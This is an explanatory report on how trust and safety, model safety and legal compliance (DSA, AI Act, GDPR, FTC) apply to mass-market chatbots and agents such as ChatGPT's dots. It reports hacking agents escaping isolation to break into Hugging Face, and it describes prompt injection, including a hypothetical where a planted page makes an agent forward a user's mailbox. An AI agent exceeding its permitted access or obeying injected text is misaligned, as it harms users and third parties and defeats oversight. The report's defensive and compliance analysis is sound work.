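# Scaling trust, safety and compliance work for consumer AI products and agents

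## What changes when an AI model becomes a mass-market product

A consumer AI product is a service, usually an app or a website, that lets the general public use an AI model. The model is a trained program that produces text, images or speech. The company builds the rest of the product around it, including accounts, payment, memory of earlier conversations, connections to other services, filters and a help desk. Making the whole product safe and lawful takes people from three fields that developed separately.

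Model safety research comes from the AI laboratories. Researchers train a model to refuse certain requests, run evaluations (standard tests of what a model can do and how it behaves) and carry out red teaming, in which testers try to draw harmful output from it. They study the model, and they do most of this work before its release.

Trust and safety is the work of setting rules for a product's use, finding violations and harm, and acting on them. It developed at social networks, online shops and gaming services, and its staff work with accounts, messages and complaints. Compliance is the work of meeting legal duties and keeping evidence of it. A compliance officer wants to know which law applies, when it takes effect, and which document would satisfy a regulator.

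Suppose a man uses a chatbot to write messages threatening to publish someone's intimate pictures unless she pays. The safety researcher asks how often the model complies with such requests, and retrains it. The trust and safety analyst asks what else the account has done and whether to close it. The compliance officer asks whether the victim is a child, whether the law then requires a report to the authorities, and whether anyone kept a record. The company can still fail even if all three do their jobs well. For instance, if the analyst never tells the researcher about the case, the model will keep writing the same messages for other accounts.

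The World Economic Forum's *Why we need to make safety the product to build better bots*, published in August 2025, argues for joining AI safety with trust and safety. It says public debate confuses the safety of general-purpose models with the safety of the products people use every day, and focuses on the models. Yet the harms already alleged involve products, such as chatbots encouraging self-harm, sexual images of people who never consented, and child sexual abuse material. AI safety can contribute catalogues of risks and a habit of research collaboration, while trust and safety can contribute international standards, forums where companies work together on the hardest problems, and decades of practice in weighing harmful content against users' right to information. The article also notes that one company may develop a model, run the servers, sell the product and use the same model to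 moderate content. This makes it hard to divide responsibility by position in the supply chain, and is a reason to start from the person using the product.

This opinion piece contains no measurements. Its boldest claim is that although the risks may be new, "the practices that can address them are not". In *Your generative AI product is evolving fast*, Potapov argues that the older frameworks may not fit. She works for the Tech Coalition, an alliance of more than 60 technology companies against the online sexual exploitation of children. Earlier platforms distributed what people made, she points out, whereas a generative product makes the content itself. New abilities can also combine. Adding voice cloning to a text generator lets users impersonate someone's relative with a generated script, which neither ability allowed alone. And a companion that remembers its user and builds rapport can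 be used for manipulation in ways that a chatbot without memory cannot. Potapov's job is recruiting members, and her article ends with an invitation to get in touch, so it is fair to discount her claims somewhat, but the mechanisms she describes are plausible anyway. Both pieces are probably right about different things. The routine of writing a rule, finding violations and acting on them carries over from social media, but the particular detectors and rules often won't.

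### How many users, and which agents

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), from its developer conference on September 29, reports that the company has 1.2 billion weekly users. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported "1B+" monthly active users for its Gemini app in its October results presentation. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, compares that with 650 million a year earlier. The OpenAI and Google figures aren't directly comparable, because someone who opens an app once a month is included in a monthly count but would appear in a weekly count in only about one week out of four.

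For most of their short history, consumer AI products were chatbots, which answered users' messages and left any action to the user. An agent is an AI feature that takes actions for a user, such as filling in forms, sending messages or buying things. OpenAI added an agent to ChatGPT in July 2025, and *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) includes the example of planning a Japanese breakfast for four and buying the ingredients.

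Other products have since replaced that one. One is ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer tasks. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Agent That Executes Complex Workflows*, OpenAI released it on every plan in its desktop app, while the web and mobile versions went first to the more expensive plans and to schools and businesses. Another is the "dot". OpenAI's *Introducing dots* described dots in September 2026 as "always-on agents", and on December 2 the company extended them to Plus subscribers worldwide. Each dot has its own cloud computer and keeps working between conversations. *OpenAI розгортає агента Dots для ChatGPT Plus* (Сизов, 2026) describes dots booking restaurant tables, ordering groceries and writing emails in the user's name, with access to more than 10,000 plug-ins, and lists Meta's Muse among the rival assistants. Google chief executive Sundar Pichai told investors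 in October that people already use the Gemini app for multi-step tasks and that agent features would come to Search next, as Rijo reports.

Dots, though widely available, are limited to subscribers aged 18 and over, and the Free and Go plans do not include them, according to Thesis9's *Does ChatGPT Plus Have a Dot Now?* (2026). DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, citing Bloomberg, puts ChatGPT's paying users above 100 million, or roughly one in twelve weekly users. So the more independent agents have gone first to paying adults, who are a minority of users but still a very large group.

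### What scale does to a safety problem

Rare events become daily ones. The arithmetic takes one line:

1/1,000,000 × 500,000,000 conversations a day = 500 events a day

The assumed volume of 500 million conversations a day is modest, since a product with 1.2 billion weekly users would reach it at about three conversations per user per week. A team that holds 10,000 ordinary conversations with the model has about a 1% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million failure even once, and would need around three million conversations for a 95% chance. The team can truthfully report that it found no failures even though the product will fail 500 times on its first day. Red teamers who target a specific weak spot do far better, but they have to guess where it is.

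The users change too. A research model's testers know what they are dealing with, but a mass-market product reaches everybody, including children and people in crisis. If one in a thousand of ChatGPT's weekly users were in crisis (an assumed share, to show scale), that would be 1.2 million people. An adults-only rule does not keep out every child, and Potapov points to shared devices, borrowed accounts and imperfect age checks. She adds that an adult can harm a child who has never used the product, by using it to write grooming messages and sending them elsewhere.

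Ordinary users may hit a failure by accident once in a million conversations, but an abuser can search for it and repeat it. Once he shares the trick, the old rate no longer predicts how often the failure will occur. Abusers also spread their work across companies. In one sequence that Potapov describes, a text tool writes the manipulative script, a voice tool imitates someone the victim trusts, and an image tool supplies false evidence. Each company sees only one step, which may look harmless because, for example, a persuasive letter contains nothing explicit for a filter to catch.

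Users of a mass-market AI product may speak more languages than an English-speaking safety team expects. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that over half of ChatGPT's active adult users now mainly use a language other than English, most commonly Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. Among languages with at least a million active users, Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese have grown most in share since July 2023. A company with a similar mix of users that has tested its filters only in English has tested them for less than half of its users. It also needs reviewers who can tell a threat from a joke in Burmese. Expanding to more countries also means complying with more laws. When OpenAI brought dots to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland in December 2026, the same feature became subject to several more sets of rules.

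Every check costs money and takes time. At 500 million conversations a day, an automated check that costs a hundredth of a cent comes to $50,000 a day, or about $18 million a year. Human review costs much more. If automated checks sent one conversation in a thousand to a human reviewer, and each review took five minutes, the company would need about 5,200 reviewers working eight-hour shifts every day. Delay is less visible in the accounts, but users notice it. A half-second delay before an answer is tolerable, but the same delay before each of an agent's forty steps adds twenty seconds. If a step needs the user's approval, the agent may have to wait until the next morning to continue.

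### Counting harm in 1,000 conversations

Companies can't read every conversation, so they rely on classifiers, which are automated systems that sort messages, conversations, accounts or actions into categories such as allowed and suspect. Classifiers make mistakes, and a few terms describe how many and what kind. For example, 10 out of 1,000 conversations might be harmful, while a classifier flags 40.

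| | Truly harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 958 | 960 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful, here 10 in 1,000, or 1%. A false positive is a harmless case that the system flags, and there are 32 of them. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, here 8 out of 40, or 20%. Recall is the share of harmful cases that the system flags, here 8 out of 10, or 80%.

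The classifier catches most of the harm, but four out of five of its flags are wrong. A company that publishes only one of these figures gives a misleading picture. Precision drops much further when harm is far rarer than 1%, as most serious harm is.

Prevalence is how often a given harm occurs among all users or conversations, whether or not it is caught. In the table it equals the base rate, 1%, but the base rate depends on which cases are being reviewed. Among the 40 flagged conversations, the base rate is 20%, while the prevalence in the product is still 1%. Prevalence also depends on whether it is measured across users or conversations. If all 10 harmful conversations came from 2 of 400 users, the prevalence among users would be 0.5%.

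A company never sees this full table. It sees 40 flagged conversations and, after review, 8 real cases. The 2 cases the classifier missed are among the 960 unflagged conversations, which nobody has reviewed. To estimate recall or prevalence, reviewers also have to check a random sample of those 960.

### What agents add

A chatbot's bad answer usually does harm only if the user acts on it, and the user can ignore it, doubt it or look it up first. Not every user will, and the words alone can harm someone in distress. An agent can send an email or complete a payment before anyone notices a mistake. The user can undo some of these actions, for example if a shop gives a refund, but can't make a recipient unread a message.

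Consumer agents can also affect people who don't use them. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives household examples. A dot that watches apartment listings mostly reads, and a mistake wastes the user's time. A dot that notices a lower price on a recently bought television may start a refund request with the store, but only once the user approves. A dot that helps rearrange shifts at a volunteer event changes other people's schedules. The volunteers never accepted OpenAI's terms, can't see the conversation behind the change and can't stop the dot. A trust and safety team that relies on complaints from its own users may never hear from these volunteers.

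According to the same page, dots will "find ways to help before you ask". This complicates detection, because much of the checking on a chatbot covers what the user typed and what the model replied, and here the user may have typed nothing. Any harm lies in a series of actions, each of which may be unremarkable. Longer tasks also make mistakes more likely. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors, finishes twenty steps without a mistake only about 82% of the time.

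Dots can now sign in to websites with the user's stored passwords, and US Plus subscribers can approve and complete purchases inside ChatGPT (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). An agent that has these powers and reads web pages and emails is also exposed to prompt injection, which is text placed in a page, email or file to make an AI system follow someone other than its user. One of the main design decisions for any such product is which actions should require a confirmation, a pause in which the agent asks the user to approve a specific action.

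### Where safeguards sit

A safeguard is any measure that prevents, detects or limits harm. It can be part of the model, the product or the staff's procedures, and where it sits largely determines how fast a company can change it and what it can catch.

Developers build safeguards into a model through training. They remove abuse material from the training data, which Potapov counts among the minimum measures for a launched model, and they train the model to refuse dangerous requests. These safeguards carry over to every app built on the model. They are slow to change because a fix requires more training and another round of tests. They also work most of the time, but not always.

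Product safeguards surround the model and include age checks, classifiers that scan prompts before the model responds or outputs before the user sees them, limits on what an agent may open, and confirmations. With dots, users can also pause the agent. A company can change many of these safeguards within hours, but they cover only what passes through the product. When someone takes a model whose inner workings can be modified, retrains it to produce abuse images and sells the result, the original developer's product safeguards do not apply. Potapov says companies have already documented this pattern.

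Staff procedures cover who reviews a flagged case, when it is escalated to more senior or more specialised reviewers, and when the law requires a report and to which body. They are the slowest safeguards per case, but the only ones that apply human judgement. Potapov advises companies to settle escalation and reporting procedures with lawyers before red teaming on child safety begins, because the testers may come across material that is illegal to handle.

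Multiplying the miss rates of separate safeguards gives their combined miss rate only if they fail independently, and often they won't. If a model lets through one harmful request in ten and a classifier misses one in ten, independent failures would let one in a hundred past both. But a request in Burmese may get past both because both learned mostly from English, and then reach a reviewer who can't read it.

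## Turning legal duties into product requirements

Few laws specify what an engineer should build. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), for example, requires the largest online services to keep a public archive of the advertisements they show. It does not specify how precisely a chatbot company must describe the conversation topic that triggered an advertisement, or which team should check for missing entries. The duty becomes a product requirement once the company has named an owner, described a change to the product, decided what evidence will show that the change works, and set a deadline. Teams have to plan the evidence from the start because they cannot later reconstruct logs that the product did not keep.

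### ChatGPT becomes a very large search engine

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the DSA, a category that had held only Google Search and Microsoft's Bing. A service qualifies when it averages 45 million monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT had 159.1 million. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) notes that OpenAI supplied this figure and that the Commission publishes such counts without endorsing the method. The figure covers people who used ChatGPT's search function, averaged over the six months to 31 March, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission* (2026).

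OpenAI had plenty of warning. Its search function averaged 120.4 million EU users in the six months to September 2025, as Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) report in *Between search and platform*. When the company disclosed that number in October 2025, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that officials were considering designation (Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) recounts the exchange and argues that they should go ahead). That left ten months to prepare before the formal period began. Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* says the law firm's American clients tend to start too late, often because nobody noticed a product's features gradually coming within the scope of the law until the user figures were public. The firm sells advice on this, but the remedy it implies takes little effort. Services must publish their EU user numbers every six months anyway, so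 a compliance team can plot them and begin work at, say, 30 million.

The formal period is four months from the day the Commission notifies the company, but sources give different end dates. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* gives "by January 2027", PPC Land gives the end of December 2026, and both Creatives Unite and MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU's DSA* (2026) give the end of November. November can't be right, since it allows only three months. If OpenAI received its notice on 31 August, the four months end on 31 December, so the other two dates may be only days apart. A product manager who has not seen the notice should plan for 31 December.

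A company that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, or €1.2 billion for a company with sales of €20 billion. Mast, who heads a research unit at the Leibniz Institute for Media Research in Hamburg, points out in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf* (2026) that no sanction follows automatically if OpenAI misses the 1 January deadline. The case against the shopping service Temu shows the likely pace of enforcement. The Commission designated Temu in May 2024, opened proceedings that October, sent preliminary findings in July 2025 and fined it €200 million in May 2026.

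### What the duties ask of the product

The first duty is a risk assessment. The company must examine how its service could contribute to the spread of illegal content or harm minors, users' physical and mental well-being, fundamental rights, elections and public security. It must repeat the assessment every year and before launching any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Slaughter and May, another law firm, expects the pre-launch assessment to be especially awkward for AI companies, whose products change constantly and who have little guidance.

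In product terms, this is a gate in the release process, and someone has to decide which changes must pass through it. A new voice mode that sounds like a friend probably should, but a new font should not. Model updates are harder to judge because they may change the answers to every question about self-harm without changing the interface. One workable rule is to require an assessment whenever an update moves the company's own test results on a listed risk by more than a set margin. Test results alone are not enough, however. Mast notes that chatbot developers already run laboratory experiments on their services, and says reviewers should also look at how people in the EU use them. That requires a random sample of EU users' conversations, with suitable privacy protections.

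Mitigation is the duty to act on what the assessment finds. Suppose it finds that ChatGPT often gives Germans outdated polling dates. The product change might be to make the model search the electoral authority's website before answering any question about voting, and the evidence would be the error rate before and after the change. If the assessment only lists "electoral misinformation" as a medium risk and cites an existing usage policy, engineers can't tell what to change.

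Independent auditors then check each year whether the assessment and the mitigations are adequate. They need evidence, including test results tied to model versions and the minutes of launch decisions. It is uncomfortable to hand over minutes showing that a launch went ahead over someone's objection, but auditors would find it hard to believe a record with no disagreements.

The advertising repository is the most concrete duty. ChatGPT began showing advertisements to users of its Free and Go plans in Europe in August 2026, choosing them at first by conversation topic, general location and type of device, according to PPC Land. The public repository must show each advertisement's content, advertiser, period, targeting parameters and reach, and keep the entry for a year after the advertisement last ran. The advertising system therefore has to save the targeting when it serves each advertisement.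 The topic labels also need care, because a label such as "recently diagnosed with diabetes" would reveal to the public that advertisers can reach people through their illnesses. The Commission fined the social network X €120 million in December 2025 over failures in its repository and other breaches.

Researcher access fits a chatbot less well. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) describes two routes. Researchers vetted by the authorities can request internal data to study systemic risks or to judge whether the company's mitigations work. Other researchers, including those at nonprofits, have a right to whatever is publicly accessible on the service. This second right covers millions of posts on a social network but very little on a chatbot, where conversations are private, so researchers have to rely mostly on the vetted route. OpenAI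 would need a way to draw samples of conversations stripped of identifying details, or to let researchers send large numbers of test questions. Demand may be modest at first. PPC Land reports that German authorities had received eight applications by the end of 2025, and that applicants withdrew six.

### Does the law reach the conversation or only the search?

ChatGPT searches the web to answer some prompts and answers others from what the model learned in training. Lorente and Gardhouse, of the nonprofit The Future Society, cite an estimate that 46% of prompts trigger a search. If the duties cover only those, they exclude more than half of all prompts.

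Journalists at Politico took the narrow view after the designation. In their example, reported by Stan (2026) in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, a request to name the candidates in a local election should now fall under the DSA, while a conversation about whom to vote for may not. Mast's wording also suggests the narrow view. He finds the designation defensible because the DSA lets a search engine show its results in any format, but he calls ChatGPT a search engine only to the extent that it searches the web and uses what it finds. The narrow view also fits the user count that triggered the designation, which was 159.1 million search users.

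The broader reading starts from the duty to assess risks that arise from a service "and its related systems". Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function may well be such a system. They also argue that even if it isn't, regulators can examine the model's design and training, because these affect the information ChatGPT shows people. The Commission's announcement supports this reading, since it calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and says the Commission's powers to investigate extend to "any related system". Their comparison with Snapchat gives weaker support, because the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and left out its private messaging, which is closer to the narrow view. Both work for an agency that advises on technology policy, and they had been arguing for ChatGPT's designation since 2023.

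Lorente and Gardhouse go further and argue that ChatGPT does the job of a search engine even when it doesn't search, since it answers the same questions from knowledge gathered on the web. They concede that the DSA counts a search engine's users by their exposure to indexed information, and that training a model leaves no index in the ordinary sense. They would also treat ChatGPT as partly a platform, because users can build and share customised versions of it. Stan explains that the Commission may have been wary of that label because platform law gives companies a safe harbour from liability for what their users upload. Applying it to a chatbot would imply that the model's own words are someone else's content.

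MLex reports that a cross-party group of EU lawmakers has asked the Commission whether search and conversation are one service or two. On the text alone, the narrow reading looks slightly stronger for a conversation that never uses the web, but it is a poor basis for product design. ChatGPT determines automatically when to search, often in the middle of a conversation, and the risks to minors and to mental health that the company has to assess arise mostly in conversation. Safeguards that switched on only when the model opened a web page would be odd to build and even harder to defend. It makes more sense to apply the safeguards to every conversation and record whether each answer used search, so that the company can report the figures under either reading. Agents make the distinction harder to draw, because a dot that watches apartment listings for weeks is searching the web even if its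 users don't call it search.

### The AI Act and the incident clocks

While the DSA looks at the service, the EU's AI Act regulates AI models and systems themselves, and some of its duties already apply to consumer chatbots. Since February 2025 the Act has banned certain practices, including manipulative techniques that cause significant harm and the exploitation of people's weaknesses due to age or disability. Since August 2025 developers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, and developers of the most powerful models must also assess systemic risks and report serious incidents. Article 50 followed on 2 August 2026, the date Forkast gives for the start of enforcement. It requires chatbot providers to let people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. It also requires providers to mark generated text, sound and images in a form machines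 can detect.

The changes to the Act's timetable mainly concern high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers. A general chatbot usually isn't high-risk, but the changes may still affect its deadline for marking. In November 2025, the Commission proposed giving generators on the market before August 2026 extra time to add marking, so older and newer products may face different dates. A team should take its date from the amended text in the EU's Official Journal, since many summaries predate the amendments.

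The duty to disclose is easy to meet in a chat window but harder for an agent. When a dot emails a volunteer about a change of shift, the message appears to come from a neighbour and has no ChatGPT logo. Whether Article 50 covers that email is arguable, and Forkast reports that the EU's AI Office has so far given agents only preliminary consideration. Adding a disclosure at the foot of the message seems sensible because it takes almost no effort.

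Incident rules differ from the other duties because the clock can start on any day, and the company then has between 24 hours and fifteen days where the rules set a fixed period:

- Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, a company must report a breach of personal data to the authorities within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to people is high, it must also tell them without undue delay.
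- The Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices, and its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, as Slaughter and May note. A maker has 24 hours to send an early warning after learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, or of a severe security incident, and 72 hours to send a fuller notice.
- For the most powerful models, the AI Act asks for reports of serious incidents without undue delay. The EU's voluntary code of practice turns this into periods of between two and fifteen days, depending on the harm.
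- California gives developers of frontier models fifteen days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

Suppose a prompt injection makes an agent forward a user's mailbox to a stranger, and a help-desk worker reads the user's complaint at 10 p.m. on a Friday. The company is arguably aware of the breach from that moment. The GDPR report is then due by 10 p.m. on Monday. If the Cyber Resilience Act also applies, its early warning is due by 10 p.m. on Saturday. The help desk therefore needs a button that alerts someone on call, and that person needs a tool that lists the other accounts whose agents read the same malicious page.

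### How the United States applies older law to agents

The United States has no federal counterpart to the DSA. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition, relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, a general ban on unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it misleads reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and its benefits don't outweigh that injury. Neither test is specific to AI, so if a company advertises that its agent asks before requesting a refund, and the agent sometimes doesn't ask, the advertisement may be deceptive whatever caused the lapse.

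The agency's chair, Andrew Ferguson, gave his view of agents at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026. Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* reports that he wants no new laws for now and objects to language that treats agents as people, because companies can use it to dodge liability for outcomes they caused. Ferguson argued that when somebody tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He added that "audit trails tell the real story".

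Zweifel-Keegan, who runs the Washington office of an association of privacy professionals, concludes that companies now face a de facto federal standard. In his view they need tamper-proof logs showing who authorised a task, what permissions the agent had and which limits the company enforced. The FTC has issued no such rule, and one sentence from a chair at a conference is thin support for a standard. The advice is good anyway, because the tool comparison leaves an important question open. With a consumer agent, the user gives the instruction and the company builds the tool, so "someone" could mean either of them. In a prompt injection it could mean a criminal who wrote a web page. Without a log the company can't show which of them it was. (Purchases raise further questions about who pays, which payment law partly answers.)

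Ferguson's record suggests limits to what the FTC will pursue. In 2024 he dissented from an FTC order against Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews, arguing that the order punished a general-purpose tool for what others might do with it. The FTC cancelled the order in December 2025 under his leadership. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) interprets the newer cases as targeting concrete false statements about what an AI product can do, rather than tools that could be misused.

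Late in the summer of 2026, hacking agents that OpenAI had not properly isolated broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. On 30 September, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), which relays reports by CBS and ABC, adds that the agency had opened the inquiry that summer and had not said which conduct it was examining. An inquiry is not a finding of wrongdoing. On 14 October, the agency subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents, as Curi (2026) first reported for Axios in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. A spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

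Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) cites an Axios source who said that each FTC demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. Marketing is included because a deception case compares what a company told the public with what its incident reports show it knew. The matching product requirement is a file that links every public safety claim to a test, with someone responsible for withdrawing the claim when the test starts to fail. Promises to the government belong in the same file because, as Zweifel-Keegan notes, the FTC could enforce the voluntary safety commitments that leading AI developers made at the White House in September.

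### Six worked entries

The owners in this table are examples. Each owner should have the authority to change the product or stop a launch, which a lawyer who interprets the duty often lacks. Laws on children and companion chatbots would add more rows.

| Duty | Owner | Product change | Evidence | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before a critical new function (DSA) | Product manager for that function | Release system blocks the EU launch until the owner signs the assessment | Signed assessment, test results, launch date | 31 December 2026 for the first full assessment, then yearly and before each such launch |
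| Keep a public advertising repository (DSA) | Head of advertising engineering | Advertising system saves advertiser, dates, targeting and reach | Weekly comparison of advertisements shown with advertisements archived | 31 December 2026; keep entries for a year after the last showing |
| Give vetted researchers data (DSA) | Head of data governance | Tool that draws samples without identifying details | Log of requests, replies and response times | 31 December 2026 |
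| Tell people they are dealing with AI (AI Act) | Design lead | Notice at first use; a line in messages that agents send to outsiders | Automated test in every supported language | Since 2 August 2026 |
| Report a breach of personal data (GDPR) | Privacy lead on call | Alert button for the help desk; search for affected accounts | Time-stamped incident record; results of drills | 72 hours after becoming aware |
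| Make only true safety claims (FTC Act) | Product marketing lead | Agent logs who authorised each action and under which limits | File linking each claim to a current test | Before publishing the claim |

### Rules in advance or enforcement after harm

The European entries in the table come mostly from rules that lawmakers set in advance, while the last entry comes from a general law that an agency enforces after something goes wrong. People disagree about which approach suits AI.

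The case for detailed rules is that they apply before anyone is hurt. The Commission could fine Temu for a poor risk assessment without proving that a particular shopper had been harmed. With such rules, a team also knows what it must do and by when. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor as FTC chair, wants Congress to act and calls self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026). General law may also not fully cover agents. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that experts doubt American law covers agents that go rogue, even as the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules. The main federal hacking statute, for example, applies only when a person intentionally accesses a computer, and the law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate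 hearing that such laws are poorly equipped for a break-in that no human intended.

The FTC has limited power to help people after they have been harmed. A 2021 Supreme Court ruling removed one of its main routes to winning money back for consumers, a gap that one of its commissioners raised again at a Senate hearing covered by PYMNTS. In asking for a privacy law, Chairman Ferguson told senators that Section 5 was "not the ideally suited tool" for the modern data economy, according to Mondaq's *FTC Oversight Hearing*. *US FTC shouldn’t be lead AI enforcer, Chairman Ferguson says* (Hughes, 2026) reports that he does not want the FTC to "become the general all-purpose AI regulator".

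Ferguson argues for waiting because rules written early rest on guesses about harm and can stifle useful products. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* describes him questioning the sincerity of large companies that ask for regulation, since they also want exemptions from competition law. The DSA gives some support to his case for waiting. Its drafters had in mind services that spread other people's content, and Mast, who broadly approves of applying it to ChatGPT, says that some of its provisions fit imperfectly. That imperfect fit led directly to the dispute over search and conversation. Rules written in advance don't necessarily work quickly either, as the two years in the Temu case show.

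Whether to set a rule in advance or wait and judge the results seems to depend on the duty. It is hard to write a good rule in 2026 about exactly when an agent in 2028 should ask permission, and easier to judge a bad decision afterwards. But Ferguson's own approach depends on audit trails, which a company can't create after the harm, so a short rule made in advance about what agents must log would help even a regulator who prefers to wait.

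### What goes wrong

Legal duties can conflict. A lawyer preparing for the FTC wants a permanent record of every instruction an agent received. The GDPR requires the company to keep no more personal data than it needs, for no longer than it needs. An agent's logs are full of data about people who never signed up, such as the volunteers whose shifts the agent moved. The company can reduce the conflict by splitting the log, so that it keeps the record of who approved what, and under which limits, for years but deletes the contents of the messages within weeks.

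Other conflicts are harder to resolve through engineering. On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems, following an executive order aimed at state laws that require changes to AI output (Moriarty, 2026, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*). Forkast warns that developers may have to satisfy a state's safety rules without breaking federal rules in the process. It is unclear how real this danger is, since BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* finds that all but one of the FTC's examples are hypothetical. European law may also conflict with federal law. In August 2025 Ferguson wrote to more than a dozen technology companies that censoring Americans to satisfy foreign laws, including the DSA, could itself violate Section 5. A company that changes how its chatbot discusses elections in order to comply with EU rules may therefore want to limit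 the change to the EU.

Limiting a DSA requirement to the countries where it applies takes more than a single "Europe" setting. PPC Land points out that the DSA binds the 27 EU member states but does not yet extend to Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, although the GDPR does. The United Kingdom and Switzerland have their own laws. When OpenAI brought dots to all of these countries in December 2026, a single regional setting would have applied the wrong rules to some of them.

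A company that does the paperwork without changing its product is harder to spot, because the documents look complete. In its preliminary findings against Temu, the Commission objected that the company's risk assessment relied on general industry information and too little on details of its own marketplace. An AI company could make the same mistake by copying a published catalogue of AI risks into its assessment. A quick test is to pick a risk from the document and ask which setting, filter or training run changed because of it, and what measurable effect the change had. If nobody can answer, the assessment has not changed the product. Overlapping laws make this worse. Burges Salmon warns that the DSA and the AI Act do not align neatly. A team that writes a separate report for each will have less time to work on the filters that both reports describe.

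Finally, features arrive late in some regions or not at all. Before the designation, MLex asked how far the DSA's duties might delay new models in ChatGPT in Europe. The first results are mixed. European users got advertisements without personalisation, because OpenAI postponed personalisation until it could offer them an explicit choice. Many of them will consider that a gain. Dots debuted in September but reached the European Economic Area in December. The law may have caused that gap, but companies also stagger launches to spread server load or finish translations. A delay caused by the law may hold back a safeguard along with the feature, since a new model often handles dangerous requests better than the one it replaces. The company also has to maintain and test two versions of its product.

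## Assigning responsibility and staffing the work

The person responsible for a legal duty usually depends on people in other teams. A privacy lead who has 72 hours to report a breach needs someone in security to find out what leaked, someone in operations to identify the affected users, and an engineer to fix the vulnerability. In a small company, one person can do several of these jobs, as long as every job is assigned to a named person and each person knows who is waiting for the result.

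*How do Tech Companies Work & the Basics of Trust and Safety* (Stamos, 2026), prepared for Stanford University students, lists twelve teams that a large platform uses for this work, including one that handles advertisers' concerns. A consumer AI product can manage with the eight functions below. Privacy and security have their own rows because an agent may hold its user's passwords and read their mail.

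| Function | Main work | What it hands on |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Decides what users and the model may do | Written rules, to safety engineering and operations |
| Safety engineering | Builds classifiers, blocks and review tools | Flagged cases, to operations |
| Operations | Reviews flagged cases and appeals; trains reviewers | Suspicious patterns, to investigations; unclear rules, to policy |
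| Investigations | Traces groups of abusive accounts | Evidence, to legal; new tactics, to safety engineering |
| Legal | Interprets duties; answers police and regulators | Requirements and deadlines, to product |
| Privacy | Limits what data staff and agents can see and keep | Access and deletion rules, to engineering and operations |
| Security | Protects systems; looks for ways to hijack agents | Weaknesses, to product; breaches, to privacy and legal |
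| Product | Designs the feature and sets its schedule | Launch plans, to everyone else, while there is still time to change them |

Feedback from operations to policy is easy to neglect because no launch depends on it. Reviewers are often the first to see that a rule makes no sense in practice. If they have nowhere to report this, they will each invent their own version of the rule.

### From a principle to a test

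The man who used a chatbot to write threats about intimate pictures broke a rule that exists in several forms. As a principle for model behaviour, it may be one sentence saying that the model should not help one person coerce another. Researchers can train a model towards that principle, but a reviewer can't close an account based on it alone, because a lawyer's letter demanding an unpaid debt is also meant to pressure someone.

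Policy staff therefore write a usage policy. It might forbid using the product to get money, sex or silence by threatening to reveal private images or information. The lawyer's letter is now clearly allowed, and users can tell what the company forbids.

The reviewer's instructions are much longer than the policy because they have to cover cases its writers didn't anticipate. For example, a woman might paste in a threat she has received and ask how to reply, or a novelist might ask for a blackmail scene. The instructions might tell reviewers to take no action against the woman's account and check that the model offered her help, to allow the scene unless the user plans to send it to a real person, and to escalate immediately if the target may be under 18.

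Engineers can then turn the instructions into a test of, say, 200 requests. The model should refuse half of them and help with the other half, which come from victims, novelists and debt collectors. Including the second half means that a model that refuses everything scores 50% instead of 100%.

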